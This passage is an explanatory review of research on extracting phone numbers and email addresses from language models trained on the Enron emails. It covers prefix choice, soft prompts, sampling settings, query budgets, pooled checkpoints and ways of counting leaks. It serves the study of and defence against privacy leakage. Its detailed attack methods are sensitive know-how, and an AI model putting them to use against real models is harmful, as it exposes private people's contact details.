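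Nakka and colleagues prefixed each of their six prompts with up to 100 tokens from the emails of each of the 128 people whose emails the attacker held, and used greedy decoding throughout. With its best prefix, each prompt recovered between 0.51 and 0.92 per cent of the phone numbers, or those of 10 to 18 people, compared with one to three without a prefix. Across all 128 prefixes, each prompt recovered between 1.79 and 3.89 per cent of the numbers at least once, and the six prompts together recovered 5.68 per cent. Adding versions with shorter prefixes raised the total to 6.86 per cent, or about one person in 15, after roughly 2,300 queries per person.

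The paper's abstract gives 0.92 per cent as the rate for one query, but the researchers identified the best prefix only after seeing the results for all 128. An attacker would have to choose a prefix in advance and would usually do worse. For four of the six prompts, the best prefix was the same email, which ended with the words "His number is". Part of its advantage may be that a phone number naturally follows those words.

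The researchers explain the effect using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the content of a text. In a plot of prompt embeddings for 100 people, adding an Enron email moved the name-only prompts closer to the true prefixes, while adding computer code moved them away. This fits the idea that the borrowed text cues the model toward the right kind of document, but the plot cannot establish that the shift in embeddings caused the extra leaks.

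In *PII-Scope*, the same team applied the method to email addresses. The best borrowed prefixes gave extraction rates of about 8 per cent, but the worst gave lower rates than no added text at all. Length made little difference, and 25 tokens worked about as well as 100. Adding just five tokens of header punctuation to the best name-only prompt raised its rate from 3.9 to 6.8 per cent, though a nearly identical fragment raised it only to 5.5 per cent.

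A person's own prefix probably behaves differently because it both indicates the kind of document and narrows down which one it is. A borrowed prefix indicates only the kind of document, and a few tokens are enough for that. The borrowed text does seem to need to be genuine, since emails that GPT-3.5 made up in the style of an energy company worked much less well.

The next table shows the share of people whose identifier GPT-J produced at least once under each attack in *PII-Scope*. The attacks used different numbers of queries, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

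| What the attacker submits | Queries per person | Email addresses, 308 people | Phone numbers, 436 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's name | 256 | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| The name, after other people's names and identifiers | 440 | 23.4% | 1.8% |
| The name, after another person's true prefix | 768 | 28.9% | 8.2% |
| The target's own true prefix | 256 | 39.0% | 11.7% |

The target's own prefix was the most effective, even with a third as many queries as the borrowed prefixes. Pythia was an exception for phone numbers, recovering 15.6 per cent with borrowed prefixes and 12.4 per cent with the target's own. The larger number of queries may explain some of this difference, but the best single query also recovered more with a borrowed prefix, at 5.7 per cent against 4.4 per cent.

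Nakka and colleagues also tested an attacker who can see the model's parameters. The attacker uses the 64 known people to train a soft prompt, a set of numerical inputs that replaces ordinary words at the start of the prompt. Soft prompts combined with the target's name recovered 21.7 per cent of the email addresses after 164 queries. The best soft prompt combined with a true prefix recovered 22.7 per cent in one query, compared with 21.4 per cent for the true prefix alone. A soft prompt thus seems to add little when the attacker already has a true prefix from a memorized email.

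Successful attacks can also make later ones easier. The researchers retrained the soft prompt with every address it had correctly recovered, then attacked again. Over ten rounds, the average recovery rate rose from 4–7 per cent to 8–10.5 per cent, depending on the wording of the prompt. This assumes that the attacker can tell which addresses are right, for example by writing to them.

### After fine-tuning on the emails

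To test the effect of making the Enron emails more prominent in the training data, Nakka and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on 80 per cent of the email text for two epochs. After 256 draws from true prefixes, the share of email addresses the model produced rose from 39.0 to 73.1 per cent, and the share of phone numbers rose from 11.7 to 62.3 per cent.

After fine-tuning, the success rate of prompts with only a name rose even more for email addresses, from 14.0 to 58.1 per cent, but reached only 11.2 per cent for phone numbers. Even the fine-tuned model rarely produced a phone number without the text that came before it.

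The researchers also compared two versions of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama model that another team had fine-tuned on the emails, one of them after using an automatic tool to remove personal information from the text. With true prefixes and 256 draws, the ordinary version produced 60.4 per cent of the addresses and the version trained on the scrubbed text produced 34.4 per cent. The tool may have missed some of those remaining addresses, and Llama may have guessed others or learned them before fine-tuning, but the comparison cannot separate these explanations.

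## From one greedy attempt to many sampled ones

Nakka and colleagues extracted far more of the Enron email addresses from GPT-J with repeated sampling (up to 39 per cent in 256 queries) than with a single greedy attempt. How much an attacker gains by repetition depends on the extraction probability of each target. Hayes and colleagues based a measure of memorization on that probability, and later studies use it to find which settings and prefixes cause the most leakage.

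### The chance of success in repeated draws

Let *p* be the extraction probability, the product of the target's token probabilities. A single draw misses the target with probability 1 − *p*. If the draws are independent, all *n* of them miss with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

To reach a chosen chance of success *c*, the attacker needs

*n* = log(1 − *c*) / log(1 − *p*)

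draws, rounded up. Hayes and colleagues call a target (*n*, *p*)-discoverably extractable if *n* draws produce it at least once with at least a given probability. Confusingly, the *p* in that name is the required chance of success, written *c* here.

Suppose an invented email address breaks into five tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.4. Then *p* is 0.4⁵, or about 0.010. Ten draws produce the address about 10 per cent of the time. An attacker needs 68 draws for an even chance of finding it, 224 for a 90 per cent chance, and 448 for a 99 per cent chance. The average number of draws needed is 1/*p*, or about 98, but an attacker who stops there still fails more than a third of the time.

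These are small numbers for anyone with a paid account. More, Ganesh and Farnadi (2024) report in *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* that OpenAI's cheapest paid tier allowed 500 GPT-4 queries a minute in September 2024. At that rate, 224 draws take less than half a minute.

A researcher who knows the target can calculate *p* from a single pass of the model over the training text. The same pass works for any temperature or top-k setting, because both only rescale probabilities that the model has already computed. Hayes and colleagues tested this calculation on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 continuations of each, and the observed frequencies matched the calculated probabilities.

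The formula applies to each target separately, so using an average *p* can overstate what repeated sampling recovers. If two people's addresses each have a *p* of 0.25, one draw for each person recovers a quarter of the addresses on average, and ten draws recover 94 per cent. If one address has a *p* of 0.5 and the other has zero, one draw still recovers a quarter on average, but no number of draws can recover more than half. Extra queries recovered few new addresses in the later stages of the GPT-J test, probably because the easy ones had already come out and most of the others had a *p* at or near zero.

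### One identifier under different settings

When each of the address's five tokens has a probability of 0.4, whether greedy decoding produces the address depends on how the remaining 0.6 is distributed at each step. If it is always spread evenly over six other tokens, at 0.1 each, the correct token is the most likely at every step, and greedy decoding produces the address on the first attempt. If a single rival token has the whole 0.6 at one of the steps, greedy decoding selects the rival on every attempt and never produces the address. Sampling at temperature 1 gives a *p* of 0.010 in both cases.

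| Decoding | *p* with no rival | Draws for a 90% chance | *p* with one rival | Draws for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 1 | 0 | never succeeds |
| Temperature 0.1 | over 0.99 | 1 | 0.017 | 134 |
| Temperature 0.3 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.16 | 13 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.010 | 224 | 0.010 | 224 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.0010 | 2,357 | 0.0018 | 1,311 |
| Top-k, *k* = 2, temperature 1 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.16 | 13 |

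A lower temperature always helps when the correct token is the most likely one at every step. In this example, it helps at the four steps where the correct token is the most likely, but hurts at the fifth, where another token is more likely. The best temperature here is about 0.3.

Top-k sampling with *k* = 2 keeps every correct token in this example, so *p* rises. But sampling with *k* = 40 can never produce an address whose third token is the model's 41st most likely, even if its other tokens are very likely. Unrestricted sampling could still produce that address.

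### Ten thousand passages from the Enron emails

Hayes and colleagues applied the measure to 10,000 examples from the Enron emails, with the usual 50-token prefixes and targets. Their main tests covered GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters and Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion. They compared one greedy attempt with top-k sampling at *k* = 40 and temperature 1.

Greedy decoding reproduced 0.76 per cent of the targets with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, 1.3 per cent with the 2.8-billion one and 3.07 per cent with the largest. For the 2.8-billion model, sampling matched the greedy rate after about 17 draws when a target counted as extracted if it had a 50 per cent chance of appearing at least once, and after about 169 draws when that chance had to be 99.9 per cent. Both results correspond to a chance of about 4 per cent per draw, so roughly as many targets had at least that chance of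 appearing in a single draw as greedy decoding reproduced.

The greedy rate therefore overstates what an ordinary user will see in a handful of sampled replies and understates what a persistent attacker can get. With unlimited draws, the rate rises to 9.04 per cent for the 2.8-billion model, nearly seven times the greedy figure, and to 16.07 per cent for the 12-billion model, about five times. Even unlimited draws cannot extract the remaining targets, roughly 9,000 of the 10,000 for the 2.8-billion model, because top-k sampling gives them a probability of zero.

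No attacker will reach that ceiling, though, because the "nearly seven times" figure assumes unlimited draws. After 500,000 draws per passage, only 4.4 per cent of the targets had a 90 per cent chance of having appeared, which is still about three and a half times the greedy rate.

The decoding method also changed which model looked safer. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model leaked more than GPT-Neo under greedy decoding, but less under sampling at every number of draws and every required chance of success. Within the Pythia family, doubling the number of parameters roughly doubled the sampled rate, and larger models needed fewer draws to overtake their greedy result. For a 90 per cent chance of success, the smallest model needed 150 draws and the largest needed 40.

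Hayes and colleagues also varied the sampling settings on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. When a target counted as extracted if it had a 10 per cent chance of appearing, *k* = 2 already beat greedy decoding with a single draw, at about 1.5 per cent, while *k* = 40 and *k* = 80 started below it. The larger values moved ahead as the number of draws grew, because they leave more targets possible. Temperature and top-p behaved in much the same way, so sharpening the probabilities helps an attacker with few queries but hurts one with many.

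Nearly all of these targets were passages of email, not identifiers. The exceptions were phone numbers that occur repeatedly in the Pile, each prompted with the text that precedes it. The more often a number occurred, the more likely the model was to produce it, and the wider the gap between the sampled and greedy rates, so a greedy test misses more of the risk for frequently repeated numbers.

A small error can make greedy extraction fail. In one example from the paper, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model was given the opening of a Wikipedia biography of a handball player. Its greedy completion put him at the 1984 Olympics instead of the 1988 Games, but otherwise matched the target almost exactly. Sampling produced the whole target, with the right year, about once in eleven draws. A greedy test would likewise record no leak if the model got one digit of a phone number wrong, even if sampling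 could produce the correct number.

Tiwari and Suh (2024), in *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models*, reached a similar result with Llama and OPT models. They tested 50-token passages and four-token names of people, places and organizations. They counted a target as leaked if its *p* exceeded one divided by the number of draws, which gives at least a 63 per cent chance that the target appears at least once in those draws. Sampling overtook greedy decoding after 3 to 81 draws, usually within 20, depending on the text and the decoding method. At 30 draws per target, leakage was up to 2.14 times the greedy rate.

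Developers often publish a memorization rate in the technical report for a new model, and they have mostly measured it with the greedy test. Hayes and colleagues cite the 2024 reports on Google's Gemini 1.5 and Meta's Llama 3, in which the rate came from one greedy attempt per passage. This test can easily miss a phone number that has a 2 per cent chance of appearing in each reply. Hayes and colleagues decline to set a universal limit on draws or probability, because a risk that is tolerable for a stock phrase may not be for someone's contact details.

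### The best setting differs from target to target

All of these tests fix the sampling settings in advance. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, show that no fixed choice suits every target. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Enron emails and computed the probability of extracting individual passages under different values of *k* and temperature. A value of *k* that made one passage easier to extract could make another impossible to extract. The best *k* for a passage was the rank of its least expected token, because this is the smallest value that allows every token in the passage to be sampled.

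A larger test on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters covered about 900,000 overlapping 50-token stretches of web text. With *k* = 40, the extractable share levelled off at around 1.5 per cent, even with 100,000 draws. A larger *k* raises this limit but makes the easy targets less likely in each draw, so the best value also depended on the number of queries allowed.

Liu and colleagues therefore calculate a limit that holds for every combination of *k* and temperature. If the correct token ranks *r*th at some step, at least *r* − 1 others are as likely or likelier, so its probability can't exceed 1/*r*. Multiplying these fractions over all the tokens gives an upper bound on *p*. For the invented address with one rival, four tokens rank first and one ranks second, so the bound is 1/2. No single combination of *k* and temperature raises *p* above about 0.24 in that example, because settings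 that help at one step hurt at another. To get closer to the bound, an attacker would have to adjust the settings at every token based on the correct token's rank, which he could work out only if he already had the address. The bound is useful to a developer who wants a worst case, but it doesn't predict what attackers will recover.

Attackers also cannot always choose the decoding settings. According to the paper, OpenAI's interface for GPT-5 offered no control over decoding and no token probabilities. Anthropic's interface for Claude offered some control but no probabilities, and Google's interface for Gemini offered both.

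The same study compared prefixes on 200 targets of 50 tokens each from the Enron emails. Using all the preceding text gave the targets the highest average probability, but only slightly higher than using the last 100 tokens. GPT-J's recovery of email addresses also levelled off at about that length. An automated search for a better prompt used hundreds of times as many queries and barely improved on the original 50-token prefix. An attacker who has 100 tokens of true prefix would do better to use those queries for more draws.

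### Trying several prefixes and several models

A longer prefix helps on average, but not for every target. Tiwari and Suh lengthened the prefix from 10 to 50 tokens in steps of ten and tracked each target separately. Between 33 and 41 per cent of the four-token names and about 33 per cent of the 50-token passages were most likely after a prefix of 20, 30 or 40 tokens. About 18 per cent of the names were less likely after 50 tokens than after 10, compared with 4 to 5 per cent of the passages.

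These percentages show the direction of each change but not its size. A name whose probability falls from two in a billion to one in a billion as the prefix grows counts as easier to extract with a shorter prefix, although the model would almost never produce it in either case. Still, a longer prefix could plausibly make some identifiers harder to extract. The extra text comes from earlier in the document, and in an email thread that may be another person's message. If it mentions Varrowe, it could make his address more likely where Ellingsby's should appear.

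More and colleagues tested whether an attacker can exploit such cases. They took 100,000 passages that Pythia models had seen in training and tried ten prefix lengths of up to 500 tokens on each, counting a passage as extracted if any length worked. The pooled rate was noticeably higher than the rate for 500 tokens alone, so some passages could be extracted only with a shorter prefix. An attacker who has 500 tokens of true prefix can make the shorter ones by deleting tokens from the start. Corrupting the prefix was much less useful. Masking or removing even a few tokens inside it sharply reduced extraction, while adding random characters in front reduced it less and occasionally exposed something new.

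Pooling the outputs of different versions of a model extracted more. Copies of the same Pythia model saved at different points in training had memorized partly different passages, and together they yielded over 1.5 times as many passages as any single copy. Combining two kinds of variation, such as prefix length and model size, gave two to three times the extraction rate of the basic test. Removing duplicates from the training data lowered all the rates, but pooled attacks on the deduplicated models still extracted as much as the best single attack on the ordinary models.

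For personal information, More and colleagues used an automatic tool to find 2,000 different identifying strings in the Pile, and cut each text off just before the string. The best single model produced 22.16 per cent of the strings within the next 100 tokens. Pooling several model sizes raised the share to 30.97 per cent, and pooling several stages of training raised it to 33.07 per cent. They did not vary prefix length in this test because the prompts already had different lengths.

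Part of the gain may come from making several attempts instead of one. The success rule is also generous, since a name in the prompt can easily recur within 100 tokens without the model having memorized anything. Outsiders can download every saved checkpoint of Pythia, but companies rarely publish theirs. Companies do release models in several sizes and update them regularly, training them on overlapping data, so an older version may still produce an identifier that the newest one no longer does.

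### Memorized, or merely likely

With enough draws, a model will produce almost any short string. Hayes and colleagues checked for this by running their test on 10,000 emails that the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model had not seen. With 500,000 draws, 0.3 per cent of the unseen passages had a 90 per cent chance of appearing, compared with 4.4 per cent of the Enron passages. Chance therefore explains little of the Enron result, although the unseen emails came from a collection for testing spam filters and may have been harder to predict than office correspondence.

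A model can more easily complete a short target without having memorized it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, the openings of Wikipedia passages and asked for the next ten tokens. With greedy decoding, it correctly completed 7.54 per cent of the passages from its training data. It also completed about 1.8 per cent of comparable passages written after its training data ended, which it cannot have memorized. So roughly 24 per cent of the apparent extractions could be ordinary prediction. A model could likewise predict an email address that follows a company's naming pattern without having memorized it.

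Their remedy is to measure the extraction probability of a set of matched texts outside the training data, and to claim memorization only for targets that score higher than nearly all of them. If 1 per cent of the matched texts score above the threshold, about 1 per cent of targets outside the training data will pass by mistake. For email addresses, the matched set would be the addresses of people with similar names and employers who are not in the training data. The GPT-Neo test that prompted the model for the addresses of people outside the data was an informal version of this.

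The threshold can be very low for long targets. Cooper and colleagues compared 50-token passages from books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with passages from a matched unseen book, and found thresholds from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. A passage just above such a threshold is probably memorized, but nobody could draw enough samples to see it. They therefore reserve "extractable" for targets that pass the comparison and are nearly certain to appear within a realistic number of queries. By that standard, much of the 9.04 per cent ceiling for Pythia would count as memorized but not extractable.

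Liu and colleagues take a different view of predictable text. They care about the probability that the model outputs a protected string, whether or not training on that string raised the probability. They therefore question two common safeguards, both of which concern how much difference a record makes. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the model. The membership inference test checks whether an observer can tell if a record was in the training data. If the model would have guessed a string anyway, the record makes little difference and the model still outputs the string.

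In their tests on GPT-2, noisy training reduced extraction, but stricter privacy settings did not reduce it by orders of magnitude, especially for ten-token targets. Other measures reduced extraction more when they tested Llama 3.1 8B on passages from books, using the worst-case bound and a budget of 2³² queries, or about four billion. Training the model to follow instructions and then to avoid verbatim copying cut the extractable share from 20 to 0.4 per cent. Also restricting access to token probabilities lowered it to 0.03 per cent.

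The two positions suit different purposes. An auditor needs the comparison with unseen text to find out whether a model has memorized someone's record. A person whose address appears in a stranger's chat will care less about how the model produced it, although an email address that anyone could work out from a company's naming pattern was hardly secret.

### Near matches

All the rates above for Pythia on the Enron passages require an exact match. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* also counts near matches by adding up the probabilities of all continuations within a few edits of the target, where an edit replaces, inserts or deletes one token. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 1 model had a 14 per cent chance of producing the next 50 tokens exactly, and at least a 72 per cent chance of producing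 a continuation within five edits of them.

The sum is hard to compute because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants with up to two replaced tokens. Estimating it by sampling can take about 100,000 draws per passage. The paper instead uses a form of beam search that keeps 20 partial continuations at each step and ends with up to 800 complete ones. Adding the probabilities of those close enough to the target gives a lower bound on the sum. The whole procedure takes about as much computation as 20 draws.

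With greedy decoding, OLMo 2 32B reproduced 0.61 per cent of Wikipedia passages exactly and 1.62 per cent within five edits. Counting every passage the model had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing raised these rates to 1.42 and 2.57 per cent. For Llama 2 70B, counting near matches added 1,606 passages from *The Great Gatsby*, and 1,289 of them had no chance of appearing verbatim under top-k sampling. Many of the differences were as slight as a space after a dash, so anyone reading the output would still recognize the novel.

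Allowing near matches makes less difference when the target is short. For the four-token names in Tiwari and Suh's test, with top-k sampling at *k* = 5, allowing one wrong token made a match more likely than the exact name in only 5 to 7 per cent of cases, and allowing two did so in 12 to 15 per cent. After an early mistake the model usually goes on to produce a different name, so the most likely near matches were wrong only at the end. A few corrected errors in the training data. One document had misspelled the surname of a former Spanish prime minister, and the model gave the correct spelling with a probability of 0.97.

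Near matches mean little for phone numbers, as for email addresses. Five edits affect a tenth of a 50-token passage but could replace every token of a phone number. An output with one wrong digit could still help an attacker, because only 90 ten-digit numbers differ from it in exactly one place, but he would not know that only one digit was wrong. The same number written with different brackets and hyphens can also be several edits apart, so the GPT-J test was right to compare only the digits.

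## GPT-2 XL with inserted email addresses: total and distinct counts

The tests on GPT-J and Pythia gave each prefix a single target, which counted once however often it appeared. Borkar and colleagues instead searched GPT-2 XL's output for any email address in the training data. In this kind of search, the same address may turn up in hundreds of outputs, so the total count can be far larger than the distinct count. Borkar and colleagues report that sampling extracted up to 800 times more email addresses than greedy decoding, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is based on total or distinct counts.

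### Prompts from unrelated web pages

Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on a small collection of Wikipedia articles into which they had inserted email addresses from the Enron emails. Each address occurred once. They first ran their prompts through the original model to make sure it had not already memorized the addresses.

The prompts were 25,000 ten-token sequences, each about 35 characters long, drawn at random from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The model generated a 256-token output from each prompt, using either greedy decoding or top-k sampling with *k* = 40. A program then searched the outputs for email addresses and checked them against the training data.

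These prompts come from outside the fine-tuning text, so they are not true prefixes, and nothing in them points to a particular person. Because anyone could collect similar prompts, the study measures extractable memorization.

The addresses were also inserted into unrelated text. In the samples printed in the paper, they interrupt an account of a women's fencing team and a summary of a baseball pitcher's season, whereas in a real email a name and a company often come just before the address. The experiment is therefore a clean test of whether one exposure is enough for a leak, but it is a poor guide to how often a model trained on ordinary correspondence would leak addresses.

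### Greedy decoding against top-k sampling

Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned ten versions of the model, the first on a tenth of the addresses, the second on two tenths, and so on. The table gives the number of distinct addresses extracted from six of them after three passes over the data.

| Share of addresses in the training data | Greedy decoding | Top-k, *k* = 40 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 5 | 1.7 |
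| 30% | 6 | 17 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 13 | 57 | 4.4 |
| 70% | 10 | 129 | 12.9 |
| 90% | 16 | 216 | 13.5 |
| 100% | 24 | 283 | 11.8 |

Sampling found more addresses from every version, but far fewer than 800 times as many. After one or two passes, the ratio was at most about 18.

The 800 comes from a three-panel figure in the paper's appendix. The left panel shows the percentage of addresses extracted with each decoding method, the middle panel the ratio of top-k to greedy, and the right panel how many addresses the model generated, real or invented. The text describes all three as counts of "total emails" without specifying whether they include repeats.

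The left panel probably shows distinct addresses. Its axis runs to 0.36 per cent. If that is the share for the 283 addresses in the last row of the table, the full training data held about 79,000 distinct addresses. That is plausible, since *Private Investigator* (Keum, Shin and colleagues, 2025) counted 75,307 in its own selection of Enron emails.

The distinct counts never differ by a factor of 800, so the middle panel most likely compares total counts, with every repeat included. The paper does not confirm this, and it gives the factor as "over 800" in the text and "up to 800" in the caption.

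The right panel is the least clear. The text calls the generated addresses "unique", which suggests a distinct count, but the axis is a percentage that runs to 92. The paper does not explain what it is a percentage of. It could be the share of the 25,000 outputs that contain an address, or the number of generated addresses relative to the number in the training data.

*Randomized Masked Finetuning* (Joshi, Borkar and Smith, 2025) defines "Total Extraction Rate" as the size of the set of leaked addresses divided by the number of all addresses in the original data. A set contains each address only once, so this "total" rate is based on a distinct count. Even within this research group, then, the word "total" doesn't establish whether a count includes repeats.

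If the 800 includes repeats, quoting it as a statement about people would be badly wrong. In the table, sampling exposed at most about 14 times as many different addresses as greedy decoding after three passes. The gap also depends on the training text. When Borkar and colleagues put the addresses into transcripts of congressional hearings instead of Wikipedia articles, top-k sampling extracted 9,648 different addresses from the last version of the model and greedy decoding extracted 2,753, a ratio of 3.5.

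### Why the two counts diverge

Suppose a researcher draws *n* independent outputs, and identifier *i* appears in each one with probability *p*ᵢ. On average it appears in *n* × *p*ᵢ of them. Adding this up over all identifiers gives the expected total count:

*n* × Σ *p*ᵢ

Identifier *i* adds one to the distinct count if it appears at least once, which has the probability derived earlier for repeated draws. The expected distinct count is therefore

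Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n*]

The total count grows in proportion to *n* without limit. The distinct count leaves out repeats, so it cannot exceed the number of identifiers.

As an invented example, suppose that Ellingsby's address appears in half of all outputs, Varrowe's in one in 20, and Lundry's in one in 1,000. In 100 outputs, the expected total is 50 + 5 + 0.1, or about 55 addresses, counting repeats. The chance of appearing at least once is almost 1 for Ellingsby's address, 0.994 for Varrowe's and 0.095 for Lundry's, so the expected distinct count is their sum, about 2.1.

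| Outputs | Expected total count | Expected distinct count | Total divided by distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 55 | 2.1 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 551 | 2.6 | 209 |
| 10,000 | 5,510 | 3.0 | 1,837 |

Ellingsby's address makes up about 90% of the total count at every stage. Lundry's makes up less than 0.2%, but hers accounts for nearly all the growth in the distinct count after the first 100 outputs.

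In the formula for the total, each address counts once per output. A program that counts every occurrence gives a higher total when a model repeats an address within one output. One of the top-k samples printed by Borkar and colleagues contains the same address three times.

Greedy decoding produces the same continuation every time unless the prompt changes, so for a fixed prompt, each identifier appears with a probability of either 0 or 1. If the continuation contains Ellingsby's address, 100 requests give a total count of 100 and a distinct count of one. If it contains no address, both counts are zero.

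With many different prompts, greedy decoding can produce many different outputs. If the prompts are drawn at random, *p*ᵢ becomes the share of possible prompts whose greedy continuation contains identifier *i*, and the two formulas apply as before. If one prompt in 5,000 leads to Ellingsby's address, 25,000 prompts would produce it about five times on average, and the chance of never producing it would be less than 1 per cent.

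Suppose that Varrowe's address never appears in greedy output but has a 2 per cent chance of appearing after each prompt when the model samples. With 25,000 prompts, sampling would add about 500 extractions to the total count, all of the same address.

Repeated finds of the same addresses could also explain the 800-fold ratio of totals. Greedy decoding found 24 different addresses in the version trained on all the addresses, so its total there was at least 24. If the ratio is for that version, the larger total would be at least 19,200, an average of about 68 finds for each of 283 addresses. A few very common addresses could account for most of these finds. The paper does not give the totals, so this shows only that an 800-fold ratio of totals is compatible with a 12-fold ratio of distinct addresses.

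The total count is relevant to a company that wants to know how often its customers will see someone's address, and to the person whose address keeps appearing. The distinct count is the number of different addresses exposed, which is closer to the number of people affected. It needs to be read together with the number of outputs, because new addresses become rarer as the search continues. If two identical models were compared, one after 1,000 outputs and the other after 100,000, the second would look worse.

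### Adding and removing addresses

The model trained on half of the addresses leaked 57 of them under top-k sampling, and the model trained on all of them leaked 283, about five times as many.

If each address had kept the same chance of leaking, the number extracted would only have doubled. Of the 283 addresses, 141 were from the half that both models were trained on, and 142 were from the new half. The number extracted from the shared half rose from 57 to 141, although each of those addresses still appeared only once in the training data. This is possibly because a model trained on text with more addresses writes addresses more often, which gives each one more chances to appear.

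This change barely showed under greedy decoding, which extracted 13 addresses from the shared half before the others were added and 14 afterwards. A developer who tested only with greedy decoding would have concluded that adding other people's addresses made no difference to the people already in the data.

Borkar and colleagues checked the sampled result by comparing how much of each group of addresses leaked from all the models trained on it. In 41 of 45 comparisons, the model trained on more addresses leaked more of the group. They report a probability below one in 100 million that this happened by chance. The trend is clear enough without that figure, which assumes the comparisons are independent. They come from only ten models, so one unusually leaky model would affect several comparisons at once.

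Removing addresses can also expose new ones. The researchers deleted every address that greedy decoding had extracted, fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining data, and repeated the same 25,000 prompts. The model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it produced new ones. It took four rounds of deletion and retraining before the prompts extracted no more addresses. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses had a similar effect.

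Retraining can change a model's output slightly even on the same data. To rule this out, Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned five more models without removing anything. These models output fewer distinct addresses than the models trained after a deletion. The first model had already given the newly exposed addresses a fairly high probability, so sampling from it might have revealed some of them before any deletion.

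The results also depend on when in training the model is tested. Some addresses did not appear in the output just after the model was trained on them but did appear later in training, which Borkar and colleagues call assisted memorization. They traced it largely to later training text that shared names or other fragments with the address. They found 177 such cases across their runs, and when they removed the overlapping text and trained again, all but 10 of the addresses stopped appearing. An address that does not appear when one version of a model is tested may therefore appear in the next, even if the next version was trained on no further copies of it.

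In real correspondence, addresses usually occur more than once. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned on 10,000 Enron emails containing 24,480 different addresses, the most common of which occurred 879 times. They then kept the first occurrence of each address and replaced each later one with an invented address of the same form. With 16,000 web prompts and greedy decoding, the average share of addresses extracted fell from 0.308 per cent to 0.049 per cent, or from about 75 addresses to about 12. They did not test sampling, which in the GPT-2 XL experiment found many addresses that greedy decoding missed.

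### Estimating how many addresses have not yet appeared

A distinct count covers only the identifiers found so far. Good–Turing estimation uses the number found exactly once to estimate how quickly new ones will appear. If many addresses have turned up only once, further searching will probably find many new ones, but it will probably find few if nearly every address has already turned up many times.

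The reasoning follows from the same probabilities. The expected number of identifiers that appear for the first time in output number *n* is

Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*n* − 1)

because each must be absent from the first *n* − 1 outputs and present in the next. The expected number that appear in exactly one of the *n* outputs is

Σ *n* × *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*n* − 1)

because that one output could be any of the *n*. The second expression is *n* times the first. Dividing the number of identifiers found in exactly one output by the number of outputs therefore estimates how many new identifiers each further output will bring. Nobody needs to know the individual probabilities.

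Suppose 10,000 outputs contain 200 different addresses, 60 of which appear in only one output. The next output will contain about 60/10,000 = 0.006 new addresses on average, so the next 1,000 outputs should add about six.

The yield falls as the search goes on, so 10,000 further outputs would bring fewer than 60. A better estimate for a second batch as large as the first is

*f*₁ − *f*₂ + *f*₃ − *f*₄ + …

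where *f*₁ is the number of addresses found in one output, *f*₂ the number found in two, and so on. If 25 addresses appear in two outputs, 12 in three and 5 in four, the first four terms give 42 new addresses. The formula becomes unreliable for batches much larger than the first, because small random differences in the counts are multiplied by ever larger numbers.

Nasr and colleagues used Good–Turing estimation in their 2023 study of open and commercial models. The number of unique memorized strings kept rising as they generated more text, so the number already found underestimated how much the models could reveal. They counted 50-token strings, but the method also works for email addresses if invented ones are first removed by checking the results against the training data.

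The estimate applies only to the prompts and decoding settings that produced the sample. A sample generated from web prompts cannot be used to estimate how many addresses would appear after true prefixes. With greedy decoding, further outputs must come from new prompts, because repeating a prompt gives the same output. The method also cannot estimate the number of identifiers that are so improbable that almost none has appeared. For example, a thousand addresses that each have a one-in-a-billion chance per output would almost certainly not appear in 10,000 outputs. Borkar and colleagues do not report how many of their 283 addresses appeared only once, so readers cannot make this estimate for GPT-2 XL.

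### Searching for as many different identifiers as possible

Keum and colleagues designed an attack to find as many distinct identifiers as possible within a fixed number of outputs. They fine-tuned four small models on the Enron emails and, separately, on messages from a public mailing list about web standards. The attacker, who does not have the fine-tuning text, uses a substitute model to choose 20 very short prompts that lead to many identifiers and to different kinds of text. He then divides 200,000 outputs among these prompts, favouring ones that he has used less and that produce identifiers to which the model assigns high probability.

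The table shows the number of different Enron email addresses found in 200,000 outputs. For each model, it compares the best of four earlier methods with the better of the new attack's two versions.

| Model | Parameters | Best earlier method | Private Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 2,427 | 2,475 |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 2,477 | 2,513 |
| OpenELM | about 270 million | 5,568 | 5,294 |
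| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 5,732 | 6,079 |

Across both sets of emails and three kinds of identifier (email addresses, phone numbers and personal names), the new attack came first in 17 of 24 cases. Most of the margins for email addresses are small. The 36 extra addresses from GPT-Neo could be due to chance, since a distinct count of this size can easily vary by a few dozen between runs. The new attack also had two versions, which gave it two chances to win each comparison.

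The paper's abstract gives a much larger advantage, of up to 1,254 more email addresses. This is the gap on Phi-2 between the new attack and an earlier method that samples from a blank start with *k* = 40. On the same model, the new attack extracted 347 more addresses than another earlier method, which uses prompts from the web.

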